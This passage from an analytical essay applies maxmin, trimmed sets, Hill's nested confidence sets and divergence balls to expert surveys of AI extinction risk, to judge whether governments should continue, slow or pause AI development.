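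Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the experts' median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 or 5.6, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Yet the same experts think that by 2030, with rapid progress, the average American chatbot user would want $1,500 a month to give up AI. If satisfaction is the right measure, AI brings almost no benefit that a delay could postpone. The delay cost would not change, because it is a share of the benefit, but K would be enormous, because it is the size of the catastrophe divided by that tiny benefit.

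*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the best-known argument that delay does great harm. Bostrom has long warned about extinction, but here he counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and most of what kills them. At that rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay.

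His model makes it possible to calculate a delay cost. People today have 40 years left on average, and with rejuvenation medicine they would have 1,400. Bostrom treats the current risk of death as constant, so 1 person in 40 dies each year. If superintelligence comes t years late, the share of people who survive to benefit is e^(−t/40), and therefore

d = 1 − e^(−t/40)

A two-year delay lowers the payoff by 0.05 and a ten-year delay lowers it by 0.22. The base case's losses of 0.2 for slowing and 0.65 for pausing correspond to waits of 9 and 42 years. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, which is Bostrom's middle rate, the same losses correspond to waits of 4 and 19 years. His constant risk of death overstates the loss from a short delay, because it implies that 2.5% of people die each year, while 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year.

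The base case therefore assigns a larger loss to a year or two of delay than an author who wants to hurry does. For slowing, the larger loss is hard to justify except as a deliberate handicap, which makes a verdict in favour of slowing more convincing. The 0.65 for pausing is easier to defend because, as Bostrom warns, a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, which would forfeit the whole benefit. If a pause that goes to plan lasts ten years, an overall loss of 0.65 implies a 55% chance that the pause becomes permanent.

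Bostrom favours speed, even though delays do little harm in his model, partly because his K is low. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Launching is better if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. Success adds 1,360 years of life, and a catastrophe loses 1,400 years compared with success, so K is about 1.03. If AI added only 20 years, K would be 3 and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. For K to reach 10 when counting only the years of people now alive, AI would have to add less than four and a half years to the average life.

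The answer also depends on how quickly he expects safety to improve. Each year of waiting removes some of the risk but also lets some people die who would have survived a launch. If the risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, a year's delay removes 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so their deaths offset the 2-point gain. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accordingly give a best delay of only eight months for an initial risk of 20%, compared with nine years for 50% and zero for 5%.

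If the risk falls by a tenth each year, 81% of it is left after two years. A residual share of 0.2 after two years requires the risk to fall by 55% a year. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress once researchers have the finished system to study, so he advises building the system quickly and then waiting before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). But even the rates he assumes for that burst leave about half of the risk after 1.3 years. With his K and his rate of steady progress, the base-case formula would favour a two-year slowdown only if the risk were above about 25%. The residual share and K account for most of the gap between 25% and 2.5%, while the lower delay cost narrows the gap.

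Critics have mainly attacked the decision to count only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, says this ignores what those people want, including their wishes for future generations. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population first. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he does not claim this moral view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible one.

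His paper is more useful for d than for K. The people who die during a delay are alive today, so a model of their interests is a reasonable way to estimate the harm of waiting, but it leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises Bostrom's earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, as holding that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up progress, even progress that would greatly extend human lives. That view implies a K far above 10. The base case lies between Bostrom's two positions, much nearer to the later one.

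### Why only p-max matters

With the payoffs fixed, the claim that p-max alone decides the verdict has a short proof. A credal set is closed, so it contains its own p-max. For an act a, the expected loss at p is

L(a, p) = d(a) + r(a) × K × p

Because r(a) and K are both nonnegative, the loss L(a, p) never falls as p rises. Each act's worst case is therefore its loss at the highest probability in the set, L(a, p-max). This is true of continuing, slowing and pausing, so maxmin compares the three losses at p-max.

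Two credal sets with the same p-max therefore always give the same verdict, whatever else they contain. A set that runs from one in 30 million to 20% leads to slowing, and so does a set that contains only 20%. If two methods produce different values of p-max, their verdicts differ only when a switch point lies between those values. For example, 5% and 29% both lead to slowing.

The proof works whether or not the payoffs are straight lines, but only if no act does better as p rises. It also doesn't cover uncertainty about the residual share, because the worst case would then depend on that share as well as on p.

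### Is this only pessimism?

Since only p-max matters, maxmin chooses among these three acts exactly as ordinary expected utility would with p-max as the probability. A government that is certain of 20% and one whose set runs from 0.1% to 20% will both slow down, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choice.

A maxmin chooser and a pessimist would behave differently if they had other options. In the chemical plant example, the board's set of probabilities for a serious accident ran from 1% to 9%. For a contract that pays 100 if there is an accident, the worst case is the low end of the set, so the maxmin board values it at 1, while a pessimist who is sure of 9% values it at 9. Both value the opposite contract, which pays 100 if there is no accident, at 91. The pessimist's two values add up to 100, as they must for anyone with a single probability. The board's add up to 92, and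 the missing 8 reflects its uncertainty about the probability. Continuing, slowing and pausing all do worse as the danger grows, so this difference never affects the choice between them.

The set of probabilities also shows how well supported a verdict is. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) separates two standards for preferring one act to another. The preference is objectively rational if the act has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the set, so that the decision-maker can convince others that she is right. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that she is wrong, and the paper applies the maxmin rule to this second standard. In the base case, a government whose set runs from 3% to 20% meets the objective standard when it slows, because slowing is best at every probability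 in that range. A government whose set runs from 0.1% to 20% meets only the subjective standard, because continuing is better at any probability below 2.5%. Both sets have a p-max of 20%, so p-max alone would not show this difference.

A more serious version of the objection is that, even though the choices match, it is unclear why anyone should act like a pessimist. *Knightian uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Paranoid Perry, an agent who has a single set of beliefs but expects every unknown to turn out against him. Perry avoids uncertain gambles just as a maxmin agent does. The post argues that Perry is plainly irrational and that the maxmin rule is wrong for the same reason.

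Someone can use maxmin without believing that the worst will happen. She may think only that she cannot rule out p-max, and that a choice affecting everyone should still be acceptable if p-max is correct. Whether that is reasonable depends on which survey answers count as serious.

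## Hulls and trimmed sets

A hull covers every survey answer, while a trimmed set leaves out a stated share of the most extreme ones. The choice matters because answers can vary widely. The 1,321 answers to the general wording of AI Impacts' 2023 extinction question have a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

### Building the hull

The hull extends up to the highest answer, which in this survey is well above 30%, where the base-case verdict changes from slowing to pausing. The mean and standard deviation are enough to prove this. If every answer lies between 0 and M and the mean is m, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is at most m(M − m). In percentage points, this gives

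M ≥ m + SD²/m = 16.2 + 23²/16.2 ≈ 49

So at least one researcher answered about 49% or more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates by well-known experts, from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Among more than a thousand AI researchers, at least one probably agrees with Yudkowsky, so the true maximum is probably close to 100%.

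The hull leads to a pause whether p-max is 49% or 100%. At 49%, the expected loss is 4.9 from continuing, 1.18 from slowing and 0.90 from pausing. At 100%, the losses are 10, 2.2 and 1.15.

### The argument from unanimity

The main argument for the hull comes from social choice theory, which studies how a group should combine its members' preferences. The argument assumes that if everyone in a group prefers one act to another, the group should too. In the chemical plant example, the two advisers put the risk at 1% and 9%. Suppose the contract that pays 100 if there is an accident costs 10. The advisers value it at 1 and 9, so both would refuse it. If the board's credal set included 12%, the board could not say that refusing is better under every probability in its set, because at 12% the contract is worth more than it costs. Contracts at other prices rule out everything else above 9%, and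 contracts that pay if there is no accident rule out everything below 1%, which leaves only the hull of the two estimates.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) describes a general version of this result from a 2016 paper by Danan and colleagues. Each member of the group has a utility function and a set of probabilities. A member "unambiguously" prefers one act to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in that member's set. The group follows every unanimous preference of this kind exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities lie in the convex hull of all the members' sets. A survey respondent who gives a single number counts as a member whose set contains only that number.

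The theorem applies only to acts whose outcomes everyone values the same way. Without this condition, people can agree for contradictory reasons, which economists call spurious unanimity. Suppose one minister wants a pause because she thinks the risk of catastrophe is 40%, and another thinks the risk is 0.1% but wants a pause because he dislikes what AI does to jobs. Each thinks the other's reason is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason for the government to pause. Mudekereza also considers a group that must follow unanimous preferences even when its members' values differ. The group's probabilities must then lie where some members' sets overlap. If each person gives a single, different number, their sets don't overlap.

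Unanimity is also less convincing when people have different evidence. Suppose the usual estimate of some risk is 5%, and two experts each raise it to 20% after independent tests. Combining the two tests by Bayes' rule gives a probability of 54%, but the hull of the experts' answers contains only 20%. In the base case, the verdict is to pause at 54% and to slow at 20%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers, so this effect is probably much smaller for them. Still, the highest answer is not a firm upper limit on the probability a well-informed group should assign.

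A bigger gap in the argument is that the theorem only requires the group's probabilities to lie inside the hull, not to fill it. A set containing only the median meets this requirement, as does any trimmed set. Keeping the whole hull requires a further premise, such as the one Mudekereza attributes to Brunnermeier and colleagues (2014). They consider a planner who suspects that biases have distorted people's beliefs, and they count the entire hull as plausible. Their planner prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every belief in the hull.

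This approach is neutral between the respondents, but it often gives no verdict. On the general wording it cannot rank any of the three acts above another, because continuing is best at 0%, slowing is best at 10% and pausing is best at 49%. Maxmin gives a verdict, but only by relying on the highest answer, so it loses the neutrality that was the reason for keeping the whole hull.

### One answer in 1,321

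Suppose 1,320 researchers had answered 20% or less and one had answered 100%. The hull would lead to a pause, but without that one answer it would lead to slowing. The same answer would change the mean by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Larger surveys make this problem worse. More evidence normally narrows the range of probabilities that a reasonable person takes seriously, but adding respondents can only widen the hull, because a new answer can raise the maximum but never lower it. If one researcher in a thousand would answer 30% or more, a survey of 100 people has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a survey of 1,321 has a 73% chance. The verdict then depends partly on how many people the organisers could afford to pay.

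The survey's respondents were selected because they had recently published on AI, not because their individual judgement could decide a choice affecting everyone. They were asked for one number near the end of a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. This weakens the argument that such a choice should satisfy even the most worried expert.

### Individuals or groups

The hull is much smaller if each member of the committee is a group instead of a person. In the 2023 survey, the regional medians range only from 5% (North America and Europe) to 10% (Asia), and their hull leads to slowing. The persuasion tournament shows a similar contrast. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2% for its experts on nuclear and biological risk and 4.75% for its general experts on existential risk. The second figure is the highest median of the four groups they list, but the provisional 95th percentile of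 the individual answers is 37%.

A reasonable argument for using groups is that a median removes much of the error in individual answers, and the hull then covers the disagreement between groups. This works best if the groups differ in what they know or how they reason, as superforecasters and AI researchers do. It works less well if a group contains a large minority with a very different view. If 49% of a group answered 60% and everyone else answered 5%, its median would still be 5%.

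The verdict also depends on how we divide people into groups. When two groups merge, the median of the combined group lies between their separate medians, so splitting a group never narrows the hull of medians and often widens it. If we keep splitting until each group contains one person, we get the hull of individuals again. Someone who wanted a pause verdict could get it by making the groups small enough, so anyone who uses group medians should choose the groups before seeing the answers.

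### Trimming by rank

A trimmed set is still built from individual answers, but it limits the influence of any one of them. It is the interval from the lowest to the highest answer that remains after a chosen share is removed from each end of the sorted list. Keeping the middle half of 1,321 answers means removing 330 from each end, which leaves 661. The highest of these, the 991st answer from the bottom of the full list, is p-max.

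The upper end of the middle half is probably 20% but could be anywhere from 19% to 24%. The verdict is to slow across that whole range. The expected loss from slowing is 0.58 at 19% and 0.68 at 24%, while the loss from pausing is about 0.75 or slightly more in both cases, and the loss from continuing is far higher.

Trimming removes answers from both ends, but only the cut at the top affects p-max. Trimming can therefore make a maxmin verdict less cautious but never more. On this survey, no trimming share makes continuing the maxmin choice. Even if we trimmed everything except the median, p-max would be 5%, and the maxmin choice would still be to slow.

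The verdict changes from pausing to slowing when the trimming share exceeds the share of answers that are 30% or higher. Summary statistics give only a range for the share of such answers. It is at most 25%, because the upper quartile is at most 24%.

The lower limit comes from the standard deviation. The average of the squared answers is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the mean, or 23² + 16.2² ≈ 791. Half of the answers are at most 5%, so they add at most 0.5 × 5² = 12.5 to this average. The next quarter are at most 24% and add at most 0.25 × 24² = 144. In the top quarter, let s be the share of all answers that are 30% or higher. Each of these is at most 100%, and the others are below 30%. To reach 791, we need

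12.5 + 144 + 900(0.25 − s) + 10,000s ≥ 791

so s is at least 4.5%, or about 60 people. The change in verdict therefore lies somewhere between a trim of 4.5% from each end and a trim of 25%.

For a rough estimate inside that range, we can use a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with the same mean and standard deviation as the answers. It puts about 21% of answers at 30% or higher, which suggests that the change comes late, after removing about a fifth of the answers from each end. The curve fits only moderately well, since it puts 39% of answers at 10% or higher when the real share is 47%. The exact share at 30% or higher can be counted from the anonymised answers, which AI Impacts has put online.

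| Share removed from each end | Answers removed from each end | p-max | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the hull) | 0 | At least 49% | Pause |
| 4% | 52 | At least 30% | Pause, or a tie with slowing at exactly 30% |
| 10% | 132 | Roughly 50%, from the smooth curve | Probably pause |
| 25% | 330 | 19–24% | Slow |
| All but the median | 660 | 5% | Slow |

### Why the cut should use ranks

Some risk estimates differ by factors of thousands, so people often plot them on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally spaced. Trimming by rank removes the same answers on a linear or logarithmic scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change their order. Another common rule, removing everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, can remove different answers on the two scales.

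An invented sample of ten answers shows the difference: 0.001%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

| Rule | Scale | Removed | p-max | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from each end | Either | 0.001% and 90% | 20% | Slow |
| Two standard deviations | Probability | 90% | 20% | Slow |
| Two standard deviations | Logarithmic | 0.001% | 90% | Pause |

The same answers can be excluded or kept depending on the scale the analyst uses. On the probability scale, the mean is 14.4% and the standard deviation is about 26 points, so the upper limit is about 66% and the answer of 90% is excluded. The lower limit is negative, so no low answer can be excluded. On the logarithmic scale, 0.001% is far from the rest, but the upper limit is above 800%, so no high answer can be excluded.

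In the real survey, the two-standard-deviation rule on the probability scale would remove answers above 62%. Answers of 50% would stay in, and one of them is enough for a pause verdict. On the logarithmic scale, the rule would probably remove no high answers. It also cannot handle an answer of exactly 0%, which has no logarithm. Trimming by rank avoids these problems, although someone still has to choose what share of answers to trim.

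### Careless answers and informed ones

The usual reason for trimming is that extreme answers are often mistakes. The survey's questions about the dates of AI milestones give some idea of how common mistakes are. On these questions, 206 of 2,752 respondents (about 7.5%) made the logical error of giving a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed 555 of 17,793 answers (about 3%) for this reason.

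The extinction question asks for only one number, so it has no similar check. If 3% of its answers were careless too, and all of them were at the top, removing them would still leave a pause (or a tie at exactly 30%), because at least 4.5% of the answers are 30% or higher. If 7.5% were careless, removing them might be enough to change the verdict, but probably wouldn't be if the real share of high answers is close to 21%. Carelessness justifies moving from the hull to a lightly trimmed set, but not removing a quarter of the answers from each end.

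Statisticians do trim this heavily for other purposes. Grace and colleagues used a test based on trimmed means to compare the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and found that the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task had moved about 12 years closer. Some respondents had answered "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years in the 2023 data, and one such answer would dominate an ordinary mean. Trimming makes sense there because the test concerns the centre of the distribution, which extreme answers make harder to find. But maxmin depends on the top of the distribution, which trimming removes.

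Extreme answers may also come from people who know more than the rest. Hinton helped to invent modern neural networks, and it would be strange to treat his 50% estimate as a mistake. If he had taken part, trimming all answers of 30% or more would have removed his, along with those of everyone who shares his view. *The Economics of p(doom)* also cites a finding that AI experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a controllable tool give low estimates, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent give high ones. If that is right, heavy trimming removes much of one camp's opinion as well as noise.

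People with moderate answers may not know more either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. This weakens the case for trusting the middle of the distribution, but it doesn't show that the highest estimates are right, since someone can know the concepts well and still overestimate the danger.

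The 2023 survey offers only thin evidence on whether knowledge goes with high estimates. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a higher median, but that doesn't show who gave the answers of 50% or 100%. The survey's separate question about how good or bad the outcome will be is even less help, because two of Grace and colleagues' tables seem to conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%. In the other, people who had thought more gave the same outcomes a median of only 5%.

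### What track records add

A record of poor forecasts would be a better reason to exclude someone than an unusual answer. AI Impacts points out that researchers' predictions differ so widely that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, even if their combined judgement is good. But this applies to people in the middle as well as those at the ends, so it gives no reason to remove one group rather than the other.

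The persuasion tournament included short-range questions alongside those about 2100, partly to provide such records. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-range forecasts in 2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. More accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-range risk.

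These results don't support excluding either group or giving one more weight. The errors about AI progress are a reason to be less confident in the superforecasters' very low estimate of extinction risk (0.38%), which may rest partly on the belief that powerful AI is far away. But a forecaster who misjudged how fast AI improves could still be right about how dangerous it is.

Short-range questions are also a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters. To tell whether 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is closer to the truth, we would need about a hundred independent events of the same kind. The chance that none of them happened would be about 5% if the true probability were 3%, and 68% if it were 0.38%. We have no such series of trials for extinction, and a good record on questions about the next three years shows mainly that a forecaster is good at short-range questions.

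## Nested confidence sets

Forecasters' track records don't show how many of the highest answers to remove. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, proposes that such choices should depend on the importance of the decision. He uses a series of nested sets of probabilities and a rule that calls for a larger set when more is at stake. Statisticians' confidence intervals at levels such as 90%, 95% and 99% are also nested. On the AI Impacts survey, the statisticians' sets always lead to slowing, while Hill's can lead to slowing or pausing.

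### A confidence interval for the average answer

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the mean of everyone it represents. For the 1,321 answers to the general wording in 2023, it is 23/√1,321, or about 0.63 points. The 95% confidence interval for their mean is therefore

16.2 ± 1.96 × 0.63, or about 15.0% to 17.4%

With a p-max of 17.4%, the expected loss is 1.74 from continuing, 0.55 from slowing and 0.74 from pausing, so the verdict is to slow. A stricter confidence level makes almost no difference. Even at 99.9%, the upper end of the interval is 18.3%, and 30% is almost 22 standard errors above the mean.

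The interval measures only sampling error, so this support for slowing is weaker than it looks. In the 2022 survey, 149 people answered the same question. Their answers had a mean of 15.7% and a standard deviation of 22.1 points, which gives an interval of about 12.2% to 19.2%. A year later the interval was about a third as wide, although the answers were slightly more spread out. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the interval on their graph of when machines will outperform humans is thinner in 2023 because the sample is larger, not because researchers' predictions converged.

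If only about a dozen people had answered, with the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would have reached about 30%, and the verdict would have been close to a pause. With a million answers, p-max would have been 16.2%. The hull has the opposite problem, since it can only widen as more people answer.

Hill himself uses confidence intervals to illustrate his model. In his example, data on a part in a nuclear reactor give a probability of failure between 0.02% and 0.05% at the 95% level, and between 0.005% and 0.065% at the 99% level. More data on the part would improve the estimate of how likely it is to fail. But the survey collects opinions, so more responses would improve the estimate of the average opinion, and the interval would shrink around that average even if the researchers all shared the same mistake.

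### Hill's ranked family of sets

Hill introduces his model with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The governor's experts disagree somewhat, but he thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views well, and he approves the factory. The project falls through, and the next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is just as likely to reach the other fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger, and the governor no longer wants to rely on the estimate.

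Hill turns this into a pair of bets. The factory brings $10,000 if all goes well and costs $1 million if it does not. The new crop brings $10 million or costs $1 billion. The governor is certain only that the probability of harm is at most 1%. He approves the factory because its expected value is about $9,990 when the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000. He rejects the crop because its expected value is −$100,000 when that probability is 1%.

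Under ordinary maxmin, a governor cannot accept the factory and reject the crop. Both decisions use the same set of probabilities, and the crop's payoffs are the factory's multiplied by a thousand, so their worst-case expected payoffs have the same sign. This follows from certainty-independence, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler kept. Hill keeps only the half that requires a governor who rejects the factory to reject the crop too, so a governor may accept the factory and still reject the crop.

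His model has two new parts. The first is a confidence ranking, a nested family of closed, convex sets of probabilities. A decision-maker holds a judgement, such as "the risk is below 30%", with a given level of confidence if it is true of every probability in the set for that level. Larger sets correspond to higher levels of confidence because fewer judgements are true of every probability in them.

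The second part, the cautiousness coefficient, is a function D that assigns a set to each level of stakes. Higher stakes never lead to a smaller set:

if s ≥ t, then D(s) contains D(t)

The decision-maker then applies maxmin to the set that D selects. An act f with stakes σ(f) has the value

V(f) = min E[u(f)], with the minimum taken over D(σ(f))

If the family contains only one set, this is the ordinary maxmin rule.

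Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that experts should supply the ranking, because it describes beliefs, while policymakers should supply the cautiousness coefficient, because it is a value judgement about how far to rely on beliefs held with limited confidence. Ordinary maxmin doesn't separate the two, since a person may have a narrow set because they know more than others or because they are less cautious. In Hill's model, two governments could agree on everything the survey shows about risk, yet one could slow AI development while the other pauses it because they differ in cautiousness.

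### From the survey to a verdict

The simplest family to build from the survey starts with the median and adds answers equally from both sides. Its members are the same trimmed sets as before, but the amount trimmed now depends on the stakes. The table applies the same set to all three acts. The p-max values for the middle 80% and 90% are estimates from the smooth curve fitted earlier.

| Set | p-max | Loss from slowing | Loss from pausing | Verdict |
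|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 5% | 0.30 | 0.675 | Slow |
| Middle half | About 20% (19–24%) | 0.60 | 0.75 | Slow |
| Middle 80% | Roughly 50% | 1.2 | 0.9 | Probably pause |
| Middle 90% | Roughly 70%, and at least 30% | 1.6 | 1.0 | Pause, or a tie at exactly 30% |
| Full range | At least 49%, probably close to 100% | 2.2 at 100% | 1.15 at 100% | Pause |

The verdict for the middle 90% does not depend on the curve. This set leaves out the highest 5% of answers, so its p-max is at least 30% if more than 5% of answers are 30% or higher. The earlier calculation from the standard deviation used the highest possible upper quartile and gave a minimum of 4.5% for the share of answers in that range. With the most likely quartiles, 1% and 20%, the minimum rises to just over 5%. Other quartiles 19 points apart also give more than 5% when the calculation requires the answers to average 16.2%.

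The verdict therefore changes from slowing to pausing somewhere between the middle half and the middle 90%. On the smooth curve, it changes at the middle 58%. As with trimming, the verdict is never to continue.

The survey can't determine which of these sets is large enough for a decision about extinction, but Hill's model restricts the choice. It requires every set in the family to be the right one for some level of stakes. If the family includes the full range, and no decision has a worse possible outcome than extinction, then decisions about extinction must use the full range, and the verdict is to pause. A government can avoid this by leaving the widest sets out of its family, but then, as with trimming, it needs a reason for ignoring the highest answers.

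A government that gives up maxmin need not pause when it has too little confidence. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) treats a person's preferences as indeterminate when her confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. In the middle half, slowing is better than pausing at every probability, but continuing is better than slowing at 1% and worse at 20%. A government that preferred one act to another only if it was better at every probability in this set would rule out a pause and have no settled preference between continuing and slowing.

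### Shares of respondents as degrees of confidence

It is an added assumption to treat the share of respondents inside an interval as a degree of confidence. If 80% of researchers gave answers in some range, it does not follow that the right probability is 80% likely to lie there. If all 1,321 respondents had answered 5%, every set in the family would contain only 5%, and the survey would appear to justify complete confidence about an event that nobody understands well.

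Hill's model requires less than this, because it uses only the order of the sets, not their percentages. The order of nested intervals is clear, since anyone should be at least as confident in a vaguer claim as in a more precise one that implies it. The choice of these particular intervals is doubtful. On the smooth curve, the middle 58% of answers and the lowest 79% both have an upper limit of 30%, so they give the same verdict despite their very different percentages. The 79% figure is more relevant to the decision, because a government that slows instead of pausing is relying on the judgement that the risk is below 30%, and about 79% of respondents gave answers below 30%.

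Hill illustrates a nested family differently, using a scientific community arranged by standing. The smallest set contains the leading scientists, and larger sets add all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone. A judgement deserves limited confidence if only the core shares it unanimously, and a lot if the whole community does. Applied to AI, this family would lead to a pause almost from the start. About a fifth of survey respondents answer 30% or more, so if leading researchers answer like the respondents as a whole, a core of ten people has about a 90% chance of including at least one such answer. The median-centred family can favour slowing only because it adds the extreme answers last.

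### The climate precedent

Climate science offers a closer precedent, because its experts already attach confidence levels to probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, grades many of its findings from very low to very high confidence. In *Climate change assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) recommend Hill's model for making decisions with such findings.

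Bradley and colleagues' main example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC's fifth assessment report concluded with medium confidence that a value above 6°C is very unlikely, which in IPCC vocabulary means a probability of at most 10%. Bradley and colleagues illustrate their approach with nested sets that fit this finding. The medium-confidence set gives warming above 6°C a probability of up to 10%, and the high-confidence set up to 20%. A planner with more at stake would use the 20% figure. That figure is Bradley and colleagues' own illustration, because the IPCC reported on this range at only one level of confidence. They recommend that the IPCC report on the same range at several levels.

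The AI surveys lack much of what makes IPCC assessments suitable for Hill's model. The IPCC judges confidence by the amount of evidence and how well its sources agree, whereas shares of respondents measure only agreement. The IPCC also has experts assess the evidence together, while AI Impacts' respondents each answered a questionnaire individually. A panel could supply what the model needs by assessing the evidence on AI risk and reporting one upper probability at medium confidence and another at high confidence.

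Even for climate science, the method is disputed. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that nobody has a principled way to rank probability distributions that are all consistent with the evidence. Two distributions may differ because they start from different prior assumptions or treat the data differently, and it is unclear what would make one deserve more confidence. The paper adds that, for most climate variables, scientists have not yet derived the distributions they would need to rank. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that this criticism rests on two misunderstandings, and describe their proposal as an incremental step towards more consistent language.

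The objection about ranking is more serious for AI. Sorting the survey's answers by distance from the median is easy, but that distance has no known connection with the evidence behind an answer. Bradley and colleagues also admit that confidence has no common scale, so one team's "high" may be another's "medium". Shares of respondents avoid that ambiguity, because "80% of the answers" has a clear meaning, but they don't measure confidence.

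### Stakes for each act or for the whole decision

The verdicts above assume that the whole decision has one level of stakes, so the same set applies to all three acts. The version of the model that Hill studies in most detail gives each act its own stakes, equal to how bad its worst outcome is. The acts can then have different values of p-max, so a single p-max no longer decides the verdict.

The result can be perverse, because a small loss from delay raises the stakes of the more careful acts and can make them do worse. Catastrophe is the worst outcome of every act, but the base-case formula adds a loss for delay, so the worst losses are 10 from continuing, 10.2 from slowing and 10.65 from pausing. Suppose a government uses the median for stakes up to 10 and the middle half for anything higher. It evaluates continuing at 5%, for an expected loss of 0.5, and the other two acts at 20%, for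 expected losses of 0.6 and 0.75. It therefore continues, although using either set for all three acts would lead it to slow. If delay adds no loss once a catastrophe has happened, all three acts have the same stakes and the problem disappears.

Hill lists other ways to measure stakes, including the probability that an act leads to an outcome below some threshold. By that measure continuing has the highest stakes, since it leaves all of the risk, and pausing has the lowest. If the government uses the middle 90% for continuing, the middle half for slowing and the median for pausing, the losses are about 7, 0.6 and 0.675. Slowing wins narrowly, but it would lose to pausing if the upper end of the middle half were above 23.75%. When both acts use the same set, that cutoff is 30%.

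Hill also mentions setting the stakes by the worst outcome of any available act, which gives every act the same set of probabilities. That suits this decision better, because continuing, slowing and pausing are responses to the same danger. A government that assumes a 5% risk when evaluating one act and 20% when evaluating another isn't comparing them under the same view of that danger.

### Counting the stakes twice

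One objection to the model is that it counts the badness of a catastrophe twice, in the payoffs and in the size of the set. Suppose a government decides that extinction is twice as bad as it thought and raises K from 10 to 20. The switch points fall by half, to 1.25% and 15%, so the verdict for the middle half changes from slowing to pausing. If the higher K also widens the government's set from the middle half to the middle 90%, p-max rises from about 20% to about 70%.

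Hill does not discuss the objection in this form, but his arguments suggest a reply. Payoffs affect an ordinary maxmin verdict only through their ratios. If every loss in the base case, including losses from delay, were a thousand times larger, the switch points would still be 2.5% and 30%. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. If the plant's possible harms and benefits are 100,000 times the bus ride's, both expected utility and maxmin treat the two decisions alike. The size of the set can depend on the scale of a decision, which the ratios leave out. Hill adds that no feature of the utility function could reflect scale in this way. The cautiousness coefficient expresses a different value, namely how willing someone is to act on beliefs she is unsure of.

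The reply works when all the payoffs grow together, as they do for the governor. It works less well for K, the ratio of the size of the catastrophe to the benefits of AI. Raising K while those benefits stay the same changes the ratio and also makes the worst outcome worse, so the decision requires more confidence. Counting both effects isn't necessarily a mistake. A surgeon planning a more dangerous operation may reasonably give more weight to the possible harm and also ask for another scan before relying on the diagnosis. But anyone who varies K to test the verdict should keep the set fixed, because otherwise the result combines a change in how bad extinction is with a change in how much confidence the decision requires.

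## Divergence balls around a reference estimate

A divergence ball contains every probability within a chosen distance of a reference estimate. It needs only that one number from the survey, whereas hulls, trimmed sets and Hill's nested sets all need the individual answers. On the AI Impacts survey, the verdict depends on which average serves as the reference estimate and on how large the ball is.

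### Measuring distance by evidence

The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no event with reference probability p and an alternative probability q, it is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D(q, p) is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away in either direction. It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If q is the true probability, each independent observation favours q over p by D(q, p) nats on average. Ten observations worth 0.1 nats each add up to 1 nat, which multiplies the odds in favour of q by about 2.7. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes relative entropy as measuring how far an alternative can be from the reference before we dismiss it as implausible.

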